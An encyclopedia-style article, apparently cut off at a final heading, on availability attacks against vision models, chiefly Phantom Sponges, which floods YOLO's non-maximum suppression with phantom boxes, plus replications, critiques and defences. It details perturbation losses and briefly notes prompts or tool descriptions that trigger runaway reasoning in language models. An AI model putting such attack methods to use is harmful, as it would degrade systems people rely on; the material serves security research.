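# Asaf Shabtai's availability attacks on vision models: Phantom Sponges and QuantAttack

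## Attacks on a model's speed instead of its answers

Availability attacks, also called latency attacks, energy-latency attacks or sponge attacks, make a machine-learning model slow, expensive to run or unresponsive. The attacker typically prepares an input, such as an altered photograph, that requires more computation than an ordinary input of the same size. Asaf Shabtai, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, and his co-authors have built two such attacks on models that process images. Phantom Sponges slows down object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. QuantAttack increases the resources needed to run image models that engineers have compressed to save memory and time. Both attacks aim to leave the model's answers unchanged.

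Security engineers divide what a system must protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a slide presentation, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applied these categories to AI. An integrity violation causes incorrect output, while an availability breakdown disrupts "timely and reliable access" to the model. In a self-driving car, an integrity attack might hide a stop sign from the camera, while an availability attack would let the car detect the sign, but too late.

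A monitor that checks only accuracy can miss an attack on speed. For example, an attack could double a detector's processing time per frame without changing the share of objects it finds. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point about any monitor that looks only at output quality in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, and note that a record of timing or of the model's confidence could still expose the attack. An attack on speed doesn't have to preserve accuracy, though. DeepSloth, a 2021 attack on networks that stop early when an image is easy, kept them from stopping early and also cut their accuracy by 75 to 99 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

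### How attackers compute a perturbation

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers. A perturbation is a computed change to those numbers, kept small enough that a person notices little or nothing. To find one, the attacker chooses a loss, a formula whose value falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants. An integrity attack might use the model's confidence in the correct label, while an availability attack might use a measure that falls as the model does more work. The rest of the method can stay the same. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) observe in an earlier survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks*, that many attacks on accuracy can therefore be converted into attacks on energy or speed by changing the loss.

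The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise or lower the loss. In each round the attacker moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, and then pulls the perturbation back inside the size limit if the step went too far. One round of a common version looks like this:

δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇L) )

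Here δ is the perturbation, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π is the operation that pulls the result back within the limit ε. The limit can apply to the largest change in any single value, as in QuantAttack, or to the length of the whole perturbation treated as one long vector, as in Phantom Sponges. A larger ε allows the attacker to make larger changes, which are easier to see.

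To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers set during training. An attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one, or send queries to the real model and learn from the responses.

A perturbation computed for one photograph may not work on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single, very small perturbation can make a classifier mislabel most natural images. To compute such a universal perturbation, the attacker sums the loss over many images in each round, so that the result has to work across all of them. Universal perturbations suit video because the attacker can compute one in advance and add it to every frame as it arrives. PGD takes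 many rounds, so an attacker who computed a new perturbation for each frame would finish after the camera had moved on.

### Sponge examples

The idea of using this kind of search to increase a model's running time and energy use goes back to Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, which appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. They observed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Designers of chips and software concentrate on the average input, but an attacker can search for the worst one, and Shumailov and colleagues proposed two mechanisms for finding it.

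The first is to give the model more pieces to process. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed dictionary. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens. With one typing error it becomes seven, and the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, becomes 16. Longer outputs also take more computation, because a translation model runs again for every token it writes until it produces an end marker. On one English-to-German translator, 15-character sponge inputs raised the energy use of a graphics processor (GPU) about 28-fold, while random strings of the same length raised it by only about half. The effect was much smaller on a test of grammatical judgement, where the model writes no text and sponge inputs of that length added 11 percent.

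Shumailov and colleagues also tried the attack on Microsoft's Azure translation service, without knowing how it worked internally. They used a genetic algorithm guided only by response times, which keeps the slowest inputs from a pool, mixes and mutates them, and tests the new inputs. With inputs of 50 characters, the delay rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

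The second mechanism, the one that applies to images, reduces the number of zeros in a network's calculations. Many image networks pass their intermediate values, called activations, through a function that turns every negative number into zero. Some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an image that produces fewer zeros takes them more time and energy to process.

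The attack was weak on image models. Shumailov and colleagues' sponge images used only 1 to 3 percent more energy than natural photographs, a difference they measured on a simulated chip because it was too small to observe reliably on a GPU. Image models usually crop or scale every picture to a fixed size, so an attacker cannot increase the amount of input. The attack could still remove the energy savings that some chips make by skipping calculations with zeros, but those savings were small. On natural photographs, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, already used 87 percent of the energy it would have used without zero-skipping. The best sponge images raised that to 90 percent, and an image that removed every saving would have used only about 15 percent more energy than an ordinary one. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that, in general, an attack of this type can at most undo the optimisation,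 and only on hardware that has it. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that much simpler attacks do about as well in a fraction of the computing time. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, images of a single uniform colour can serve as sponge examples with no added computation.

Even the small effect on images is in some doubt. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) left sponge examples out of their comparisons because the complete code was not public and they "failed to reproduce the results". Shumailov and colleagues had announced the release of their code, and te Lintelo and colleagues did use the chip simulator from the original work. Their experiments were all on image models, so the failure counts against the image results but not the translation results. Gu and colleagues repeat the finding in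 their survey, along with a maximum of about 3 percent for image classifiers. That figure is not a second measurement, because te Lintelo and colleagues were quoting it from the original paper.

### Work that depends on the input

Gu and colleagues use the term intermediate-work amplification for what the two mechanisms share with each other and with most later attacks. Each stage of a model's pipeline passes items to the next: tokens, non-zero activations, or candidate boxes that may contain an object. If the receiving stage uses more resources when it receives more items, an attacker who can increase the number of items can increase the resources used, with an input that looks ordinary and has an ordinary size. Gu and colleagues express the effect as the resources used to process an altered image divided by those used to process the clean original.

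How much an attacker gains depends on which stage of processing the attack targets. Removing duplicate boxes in an object detector can take time proportional to the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes may mean a hundred times the work. The work of generating text grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attacker has to make the output long. Extra work may not add a proportional amount of time, because something else, such as moving data in memory, may limit the speed.

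Efficiency measures create many of these gaps. A network that can stop early, discard parts of an image or calculate in lower precision uses fewer resources on average than one that always does the full computation, and the attacker's inputs remove that saving. Attacks that work only in this way, including QuantAttack, face the same limit as sponge images, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues put at the model's maximum energy consumption.

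An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the network connection or the server runs out of capacity. Defenders respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. A latency attack can pass both limits because a single well-formed request of normal size is enough to slow the system. Gu and colleagues point out that the nearest relatives in classical security are attacks on algorithmic complexity. In one of these, an attacker picks entries that all land in the same slot of a lookup table, so each search has to go through all of them. In a latency attack, the slow path is instead in a neural network's pipeline, and the attacker usually has to find it by optimisation.

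Attackers now use the same idea against language models, where a short prompt can produce an answer many times the usual length. Models that reason at length before they answer can be slowed even more. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one innocuous-looking prompt set off tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The trigger can also be in a document or tool description that the model reads while it works.

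### Shabtai's group and its papers

The group at Ben-Gurion University worked on integrity attacks before it turned to availability. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, with Shabtai as last author, printed blurred coloured ovals on transparent paper and stuck the sheet to a camera's lens. The sticker kept a detector from finding about 42 percent of stop signs, while detection of other kinds of object stayed at nearly 80 percent. It was a physical universal perturbation, because one pattern had to work on every scene in front of the camera. To design the pattern, they used a loss with one term that lowered the detector's confidence in stop signs and another that penalised any change in its confidence about everything else.

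Both of the group's availability attacks again combine one part that does the damage with another that leaves the rest undisturbed. *Phantom Sponges* also used the same family of detectors, called YOLO, and the same three collections of driving images. An early version from May 2022, titled *Denial-of-Service Attack on Object Detection Model Using Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, called the attack NMS-Sponge, after non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. The final version, *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the 2023 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. Avishag Shapira, of the Open University of Israel, was the first author. The co-authors included Luca Demetrio of the University of Genoa and Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who was first author of one of the early papers on adversarial inputs, in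 2013.

Phantom Sponges takes its name from the sponge examples of Shumailov and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues first tried that method on YOLO, but it caused no slowdown because, for most images, the vast majority of the network's activations were already nonzero. The network also does the same number of multiplications for every image of a given size. The team therefore targeted the processing done after the network has run, where the amount of work depends on how many boxes are left to check.

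*QuantAttack* again targeted the network itself, this time the precision of its arithmetic. The paper lists Amit Baras and Alon Zolfi as equal contributors, followed by Yuval Elovici and Shabtai. It came out in December 2023 and appeared at the same conference in 2025.

All three availability papers describe the subject as neglected, each less strongly than the last. According to the May 2022 version, earlier attacks on object detectors had "aimed solely" at integrity. Phantom Sponges says this only of most earlier attacks, but still describes availability attacks as having "not yet been explored by the machine learning research community". QuantAttack says they had "only recently gained the attention" of that community. The claim holds up well for object detectors, since the catalogue of attacks by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues includes none on a detector before Phantom Sponges. It would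 have been too strong for machine learning in general, even in 2022. Sponge examples date from 2020, as does ILFO, an attack that forces networks to run layers they would otherwise skip, and DeepSloth followed in 2021. In their introduction, Shapira and colleagues cite sponge examples and several successors, and limit the claim to object detectors.

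## Phantom Sponges: overloading an object detector with false boxes

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", finds all the objects in a picture with a single pass through a neural network. The network lays three grids of different fineness over the image and outputs three candidate boxes for every grid cell. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, Shapira and colleagues calculate the total as

3 × (80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20) = 25,200 candidate boxes

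Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score and a set of class scores. The objectness score is the network's confidence that the box contains any object. Each class score is the network's confidence that the object belongs to a particular class, such as cars or people.

Nearly all the candidates cover background, so a filter discards every box whose objectness is 0.25 or less, and then every box whose objectness multiplied by its highest class score is 0.25 or less. In the driving images that Shapira and colleagues used, about 80 boxes pass. Several of them usually surround the same car, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, discards every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or discarded each one. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area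 that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual limit, which Shapira and colleagues also used, is an IoU of 0.45.

The network does the same amount of computation for an empty road as for a traffic jam. Only the number of boxes that pass the filter changes, so only the NMS time changes much. The team's first attempt, which used the original sponge attack on the network itself, might have failed on their hardware even if YOLO had produced more zeros, because ordinary GPU code generally doesn't skip multiplications by zero, as Gu and colleagues note.

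### How the cost of NMS grows

NMS has the most rounds to go through when no two boxes overlap enough for it to discard either. Each round then removes only the box it has just kept. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the worst-case running time is factorial in the number of boxes, but this is a mistake. With n boxes, NMS compares the top box with n − 1 others, the next box with n − 2, and so on. The rounds run one after another, so their costs add up instead of multiplying:

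(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

The running time of NMS is therefore quadratic in the number of boxes. If it were factorial, the 80 boxes of an ordinary image could need about 10¹¹⁸ steps, and no detector could use NMS. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later attack on the same step, also finds quadratic growth. The error does not affect Phantom Sponges, which works as long as more boxes take more time.

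For 80 boxes, the formula gives 3,160 comparisons. The strongest perturbation that Shapira and colleagues report for these images sends 19,200 boxes to NMS. For that many boxes, the formula gives about 184 million comparisons, or 58,000 times as many. But the measured NMS time rose only from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, a factor of 17.

One reason is that almost all of the 2.2 milliseconds is fixed overhead. In another of the team's tests, only about 5 boxes reached NMS, requiring at most 10 comparisons, and the step still took 2.1 milliseconds.

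The other reason is that a GPU compares many pairs of boxes at the same time. In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, the GPU sorts the boxes by confidence, divides them into groups of 64 and compares all pairs in parallel. The CPU then goes through the sorted list once and uses the results to decide which boxes to keep. This description follows Debian's copy of the code, *nms_kernel.cu*, which is from a slightly later release than the one Shapira and colleagues cite. Without this parallel work, NMS can be far slower. In tests for *PSRR-MaxpoolNMS* (2021), a proposed replacement for NMS, the ordinary method took 512 milliseconds to process 8,000 boxes on an Intel Core i9 CPU. Shapira and colleagues measured 10.6 milliseconds for about the same number on their GPU.

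Even excluding the fixed overhead, the measured time grew less than quadratically with the number of boxes. Between 9,000 and 19,200 boxes, the number of comparisons rises 4.6-fold, but the time above the overhead rose only 3.2-fold. A possible explanation comes from *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which broke down the running time of NMS on several devices. On desktop GPUs, moving data between the GPU and the CPU took longer than the comparisons, and the paper models this transfer time as proportional to the number of boxes. On small Jetson boards, which are used in robots and vehicles, the comparisons took most of the time. Shapira and colleagues didn't publish such a breakdown for their GPU.

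### The three terms of the loss

To slow YOLO down, the perturbation has to turn background into thousands of boxes that pass the filter. Shapira and colleagues computed it with projected gradient descent, using a loss with three weighted terms averaged over many images:

L = λ₁ · L_objects + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_IoU

The term for the number of objects is

L_objects = (1/N) · Σ (0.25 − objectness × class score)

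where N is the number of all candidates in the attacked image, and the sum runs over those that fail the filter. Lowering this term raises the scores of the rejected boxes. Once a box passes the filter it drops out of the sum, so the search concentrates on the boxes that are still below the threshold.

The area term, L_area, is the average of width times height over the boxes that pass the filter. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS discards fewer of them in each round and needs more rounds. They also leave room in the image for more boxes.

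Chen and colleagues consider the area term a waste of the attacker's effort. They fed NMS artificial boxes and compared the case where it discards all but one in the first round with the case where it discards none. For the same number of boxes, the time differed only by a factor of about two. Some of the results from Shapira and colleagues support this view. With 18,800 boxes, NMS took 34.7 milliseconds without the area term and 35.8 with it. But in one setting that gave a lot of weight to preserving the original objects, the search found no perturbation without the term, while with it 9,000 boxes reached NMS. An attacker who wants to preserve detections therefore has a reason to keep the term.

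The third term protects the original objects. For each box that YOLO finally reports in the clean image, it looks for the final box in the attacked image that overlaps it most:

L_IoU = average of (1 − highest IoU)

The protection term uses the detector's own output as its reference, so the attacker doesn't need hand-labelled images. It works against the first term, since phantom boxes can displace real ones. Shapira and colleagues therefore balance the two by setting λ₃ to 1 − λ₁. With enough weight on protection, the perturbation avoids the centre of the picture and adds phantom boxes at the sides, where driving scenes contain fewer objects.

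The first term can use either a box's highest class score or its score for a class the attacker picks. How much this choice matters depends on how NMS is run. The "vanilla" version handles each class separately, so it never compares a car box with a person box. If 19,200 boxes were spread evenly over ten classes, it would need about 18 million comparisons, instead of 184 million if they were all in one class. The "coordinate trick" shifts the boxes of each class to a separate region, where they can't overlap those of other classes, and then runs NMS once. The number of comparisons then depends on the total number of boxes, whatever their classes.

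An attack that puts all the phantoms in one class slows both versions of NMS. In the team's tests, vanilla NMS took much longer under this attack than under the untargeted one. It became about as slow as the coordinate trick, whose own time hardly changed. On a GPU, the code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.ops.boxes* switches to the vanilla version above 5,000 boxes, so a detector that uses this function would run the vanilla version under a strong attack. Shapira and colleagues targeted cars in most of their tests, but people and bicycles worked about equally well. The patterns look like thousands of tiny objects of the chosen class.

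### What the attack gains in time and loses in detections

The team tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 on four image datasets. Berkeley DeepDrive, the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and LISA contain driving scenes, while PASCAL VOC covers a wide range of subjects. They kept LISA for a video test. From each of the other three, they drew 2,000 images at random, computed the perturbation on 1,500 and tested it on the other 500. They ran each image 30 times and averaged the times, using an Nvidia Quadro T1000 GPU and an Intel CPU. The slowdown was similar on the two processors.

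The following results are for the small version of YOLOv5 on Berkeley DeepDrive images, using the GPU and an area weight of 10. Recall is the share of objects detected in the clean image that YOLO still detects in the attacked one, and ε is the maximum perturbation size.

| Image | λ₁ | λ₃ | Boxes reaching NMS | NMS time | Total time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 80 | 2.2 ms | 24.0 ms | 100% |
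| Attacked, ε = 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 34.8 ms | 77% |
| Attacked, ε = 70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16,000 | 25.8 ms | 47.6 ms | 45% |
| Attacked, ε = 70 | 1 | 0 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 58.9 ms | 18% |

The more the attack slows the detector, the more objects the detector misses. Some of this loss comes from the amount of noise alone. Random noise at ε = 70 reduced recall to 15 percent, about the same as the attack without protection, but didn't slow NMS down. At ε = 30, recall was 54 percent with random noise and 77 percent with the attack in the table, so the third term does protect objects.

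In their introduction, Shapira and colleagues report results from two different attacks. The first increased processing time by 45 percent, from 24.0 to 34.8 milliseconds, with 77 percent recall. That increase would reduce the frame rate only from about 42 to 29 frames per second. The second attack slowed video processing from about 40 to 16 frames per second. It used the strongest setting in the table, with no term to protect the original objects. That setting left a recall of 18 percent on the Berkeley images, and Shapira and colleagues give no recall for the video.

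For the video test, Shapira and colleagues took the first 500 frames of 15 LISA clips and added a perturbation computed on the Berkeley images, which also tested whether the attack worked on a new dataset. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds. NMS time rose from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds, while everything else took 21.7 milliseconds in both cases. All of the delay therefore came from NMS, whose share of the processing time went from 12 to 65 percent. They describe the change for a whole clip, from 12.3 to 31 seconds, as "a 251% increase", but the attacked clip took about 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 152 percent.

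The protected attack depends on scenes that resemble each other. It did about as well on the Mapillary street images as on the Berkeley ones. On PASCAL VOC, only 3,000 boxes reached NMS, which took 5.4 milliseconds, and recall was 72 percent. Objects can be anywhere in that dataset's general photographs, so a single perturbation has no reliably empty area to fill. Without protection, the attack could still send 18,200 boxes to NMS, but recall fell below 4 percent.

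Recall also doesn't count the phantoms. Those that survive NMS appear in the detector's final output, so the output would change even with perfect recall. A system that checks the number or size of detected cars might notice the attack quickly, which weakens the team's argument that preserving the original objects lets the attack go undetected for longer. The team planned to remove the phantoms from the final output in future work, which would make the attack harder to detect.

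### Attacking a model the attacker doesn't have

A perturbation computed on YOLOv5 didn't slow down YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. At the strongest setting, only 5 to 10 boxes reached NMS in those models, and recall fell to 10 percent or less. The perturbation hid most objects instead of adding false boxes. Chen and colleagues later found no transfer even between different sizes of YOLOv5.

Shapira and colleagues addressed this by training the perturbation on several models, which is called ensemble training. Each round improves the perturbation against one of the models, chosen at random. With all three versions in the ensemble, 11,800 to 14,500 boxes reached NMS in each. However, the attack on YOLOv5 became weaker, with NMS taking 20.2 milliseconds instead of 37.1. With the protected setting, NMS took 6.9 milliseconds instead of 13, which would make the whole process only about 20 percent slower than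 on clean images.

Shapira and colleagues are inconsistent about which models are in a smaller ensemble of two. The caption in the main text lists YOLOv4 and YOLOv3, while the supplement's text lists YOLOv5 and YOLOv4. The results fit the supplement's text, because the perturbation slowed YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 and had no effect on the speed of YOLOv3. If that text is correct, this ensemble also failed against the one model it didn't include. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the model's type or version, but their results support this only when the model is in the ensemble.

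Attackers may often be able to guess which models to include. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that 1,561 of 1,696 object-detection projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used one of seven popular models. Many also loaded the same published weights, so an attacker could download an exact copy of the model.

Daedalus is an earlier attack on NMS, and its loss also raises the boxes' confidence and shrinks them so that NMS can't discard them. It is an integrity attack, meant to fill the output with false detections. False positives rose to 99.9 percent of detections, and mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell to zero. Phantom Sponges used a similar method to slow the detector, added protection for the original objects, and replaced the separate perturbation for each image with a universal one. Daedalus also worked from printed posters in front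 of a camera, whereas Phantom Sponges was only digital, so the attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the detector. Shapira and colleagues suggested a translucent patch on the lens as a next step.

### Limits on time and on the number of boxes

Shapira and colleagues argue that abandoning any image that takes too long to process would not preserve availability, because a car that stops detection every few frames has already lost it. They also doubt the alternative of limiting how many boxes enter NMS, since the limit could remove real objects and cause detection errors instead of a delay. Wang and colleagues, in *Can't Slow me Down*, add that the limit is hard to choose because a high one admits phantom boxes, while a low one can reject real objects in a crowded scene.

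*Phantom Sponges* doesn't report a test of limiting the number of boxes passed to NMS, but there is some reason to think a limit could work. The detector in *BlitzNet* (2017) kept only the 400 highest-scoring boxes of each class before NMS, with little effect on accuracy for ordinary images. With 400 boxes in one class, NMS needs at most 79,800 comparisons. The loss in *Phantom Sponges* stops raising a phantom's score once it passes 0.25, so real objects with high scores might stay near the top of the list. An attacker who knew about the limit could raise the phantoms' confidence further, as Daedalus does.

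Such a limit has to come before NMS, because a detector that runs NMS on 19,200 boxes and then reports the best 200 has already spent the time processing all of them. Gu and colleagues call this an admission cap, as opposed to an emission cap, which limits only the results that leave a stage. Shapira and colleagues thought it would be more effective to recognise the attack in real time and remove the phantom boxes, but they left that defence to future work.

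## How far the Phantom Sponges slowdown holds in later tests and newer detectors

Other researchers have reproduced the Phantom Sponges slowdown on YOLOv5, the detector Shabtai's team mainly targeted. The attack adds much less time on later YOLO versions, and some of the newest detectors have no NMS step to overload. Researchers disagree about whether the delays matter in practice.

### Stronger attacks and a repeat of the original test

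Overload, a later attack by Chen and colleagues, produced much larger slowdowns on weak hardware. Because the running time of NMS depends mainly on how many boxes enter it, they dropped the loss terms for area and protection. Their loss only raises the boxes' confidence, and the search concentrates on parts of the image that still have few boxes. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 photographs and timed the detector on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small board for robots and cameras. The median time per image rose about 13-fold for the small version of YOLOv5, from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, and about 11-fold for the even smaller "nano" version, from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds. When they ran the images through the small version in sequence, the frame rate fell from 43.5 per second to 4.3 with every image altered, and to 12.3 with one in four altered.

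Much of this effect comes from the Jetson. On three larger GPUs, the same attack made processing take 3.4 to 5.6 times as long. Even on the Jetson, the delay became severe only with very many boxes. With the nano version, an image with about 11,900 boxes entering NMS took 22.6 milliseconds, roughly twice the normal time, while the median image had about 22,400 and took 128.9 milliseconds. Overload is also not designed to preserve the detector's answers. Recall was 44 percent, and the false boxes reduced mean average precision to almost zero.

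*Beyond PhantomSponges* (2024) changed the area term to reduce the overlap between boxes and increased NMS time on the small YOLOv5 by up to 550 percent, according to a survey by Gu and colleagues.

A newer attack, Groundswell, is closer to Phantom Sponges because it uses a universal perturbation and tries to preserve detections. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (2026), found that a horizontal band covering the middle 30 percent of the Berkeley driving images contains more than 71 percent of the objects. Groundswell perturbs only the areas above and below such a band. The attacker chooses what share of the objects the band should contain, and the band widens or narrows during the search to match.

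Groundswell had the same trade-off between delay and recall as Phantom Sponges. On the small YOLOv5, the most aggressive setting raised the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds but reduced recall to 18 percent. A setting that preserved 64 percent of detections took 24.0 milliseconds. The main improvement was an 80 percent reduction in the time needed to prepare the attack.

For comparison, Xia and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges on three YOLO versions, using an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU. The "protected" rows show results for their setting that puts the most weight on preserving the original objects.

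| Detector | Phantom Sponges setting | Boxes reaching NMS | Clean time | Attacked time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Unprotected | 18,900 | 15.2 ms | 39.8 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv5s | Protected | 13,300 | 15.2 ms | 24.9 ms | 63% |
| YOLOv8s | Unprotected | 6,400 | 12.8 ms | 18.8 ms | 21% |
| YOLOv8s | Protected | 4,900 | 12.8 ms | 14.5 ms | 59% |
| YOLOv11s | Unprotected | 7,600 | 15.3 ms | 20.3 ms | 8% |
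| YOLOv11s | Protected | 5,700 | 15.3 ms | 16.8 ms | 53% |

The result on the unprotected YOLOv5s is very close to the original, in which 19,200 boxes reached NMS and recall was also 18 percent. This is good evidence that the attack works as Shapira and colleagues described, on the detector and type of images they used.

The protected attack adds 64 percent to the total time on YOLOv5s, but only 13 percent on YOLOv8s and 10 percent on YOLOv11s. YOLOv8 proposes one box per grid cell instead of three, which cuts the number of boxes from 25,200 to 8,400 and the maximum number of NMS comparisons to about a ninth.

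Xia and colleagues take 30 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay for highly automated driving. Groundswell pushed the delay past this limit only on YOLOv5s, in settings where recall was 38 percent or less. None of the attacks they tried did so on YOLOv8s or YOLOv11s.

### The case that these attacks are "just fantasy"

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) concluded in the NeurIPS paper *Latency NMS Attacks* that attacks on NMS are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built a framework called EVADE to test whether attacks work under realistic conditions. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, they applied it to the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. The tests covered 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 file formats for deploying a model, 3 image datasets and 3 defences, as well as models compressed to 8-bit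 numbers.

The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a system runs. This agrees with the original tests of Phantom Sponges and Overload. The universal perturbations also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload still worked on the 8-bit models. Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that the tasks relying on the detector could tolerate the delays, and that all three defences succeeded.

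Two of EVADE's three authors, Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit, had also co-written a latency attack, DetStorm (2025). It uses a projector to create phantom objects in front of a camera, with reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds. EVADE argues that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but did not test this because DetStorm's code was not public.

The evidence on transfer is stronger than the evidence on delay. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and calculated how many boxes would be needed to exceed a deadline of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed the deadline on a GPU. As Gu and colleagues point out, they did not time every attack on every platform.

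This result depends largely on the choice of deadline, so the same measurements can support both sides. In the original Phantom Sponges test, everything except NMS took 21.8 milliseconds. A camera recording 30 frames per second allows 33.3 milliseconds per frame, which leaves 11.5 for NMS. NMS narrowly exceeded that limit under the protected attack, at 13.0 milliseconds, and far exceeded it under the strongest attack, at 37.1. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, NMS could take 78, more than twice as long as it took under the strongest attack.

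The conclusion also doesn't hold for every GPU. Overload's median of 217.8 milliseconds on the Jetson NX is well above the lower end of the range that Monteuuis and colleagues used. On the newer Jetson Orin NX, Wang and colleagues measured 13 frames per second under attack, or about 77 milliseconds per frame. That would meet a 100-millisecond deadline but miss a 33-millisecond one.

Even by EVADE's own calculations, systems that run NMS on a CPU remain exposed to the slowdown. The delay can reach 2 seconds with the number of boxes that YOLOv5 can produce. YOLOv8 can't produce as many, so the delay stays under 500 milliseconds, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres in half a second.

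The finding that universal perturbations fail on a new dataset conflicts with the original video test, in which a perturbation computed on Berkeley images made LISA driving clips take about 2.5 times as long to process. Perturbation strength may explain the difference. The video test used the strongest, unprotected setting. A protected perturbation, which preserves most detections, depends more on where objects usually appear, so a different camera angle could make it fail. This explanation is unconfirmed because Gu and colleagues' EVADE paper does not give the perturbation size or loss weights for the transfer test. The LISA result covers only one pair of datasets, and Shapira and colleagues did not show that a protected perturbation also works on a new dataset.

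Calling the slowdown "just fantasy" is therefore too strong if the attacker knows the exact model and the target is YOLOv5 running on a small board or with NMS on a CPU. The phrase is fairer for an attack on an unknown model, or for a protected attack on YOLOv8 running on a desktop GPU.

### Limiting the output or limiting the work

One of EVADE's three defences was max_det, a setting in the software of Ultralytics, which publishes YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. After the confidence filter, this software passes at most 30,000 boxes to NMS, a limit called max_nms. After NMS, it returns at most max_det boxes, 300 by default.

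The max_nms setting limits how many candidate boxes enter NMS, but its default value is too high to have any effect on YOLOv5. The max_det setting limits how many boxes the detector keeps after NMS, so changing it doesn't reduce the computation NMS requires.

Monteuuis and colleagues lowered max_det, the limit on detections per image, from 300 to 10. Under the four attacks, the number of boxes left after NMS fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, compared with 5 for clean images. But the limit guarantees at most 10 boxes however many NMS has to process, so the test doesn't show that the detector ran any faster. The lower limit does leave fewer boxes for later stages to handle, though it also discards real detections in busy scenes. Monteuuis and colleagues chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a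 crowded street can easily contain more.

A cap on the number of output boxes could save time if NMS stopped as soon as it had kept enough of them. Keeping 300 out of 19,200 would then take at most about 300 × 19,200 = 5.8 million comparisons, instead of 184 million. But Ultralytics runs torchvision's NMS in full before shortening the list, so the cap doesn't save these comparisons.

Lowering max_nms would directly limit the work NMS does, but Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of NMS time under attack at different max_nms values. Such a test would also need to count the real objects that the cap removes.

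EVADE's other two defences, PDM-Pure and JPEG compression, alter the image before the detector receives it. PDM-Pure uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations. On the smallest YOLOv8, it reduced the number of boxes left after NMS to the level for clean images under all four attacks. JPEG compression did so for three, but left 55 boxes under Overload. Both defences probably also reduce the number of boxes entering NMS, though Monteuuis and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not test an attacker who designs the perturbation to survive the cleaning. In a different latency attack that the survey covers, attackers who did this defeated all twelve simple image treatments, including JPEG compression.

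Wang and colleagues instead retrained the detector on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Their version, Underload, concentrates on the background, where phantoms are easiest to create. They train until an attack produces few enough boxes for the hardware to meet its deadline. On the Jetson Orin NX, this raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

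The defense's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the images. On the general photographs of PASCAL VOC, it lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv5s on clean images from 73.3 to 68.9 percent and raised it under Phantom Sponges from 7.5 to 61.3 percent. On the Berkeley driving images, it lowered the score on clean images from 50.7 to 34.6 percent and raised the score under attack only from 7.6 to 25.1 percent. An operator would lose about a third of the detector's accuracy on every ordinary drive to gain partial protection against a rare attack. Wang and colleagues measured the speeds on PASCAL VOC, where the loss of accuracy was smallest.

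### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

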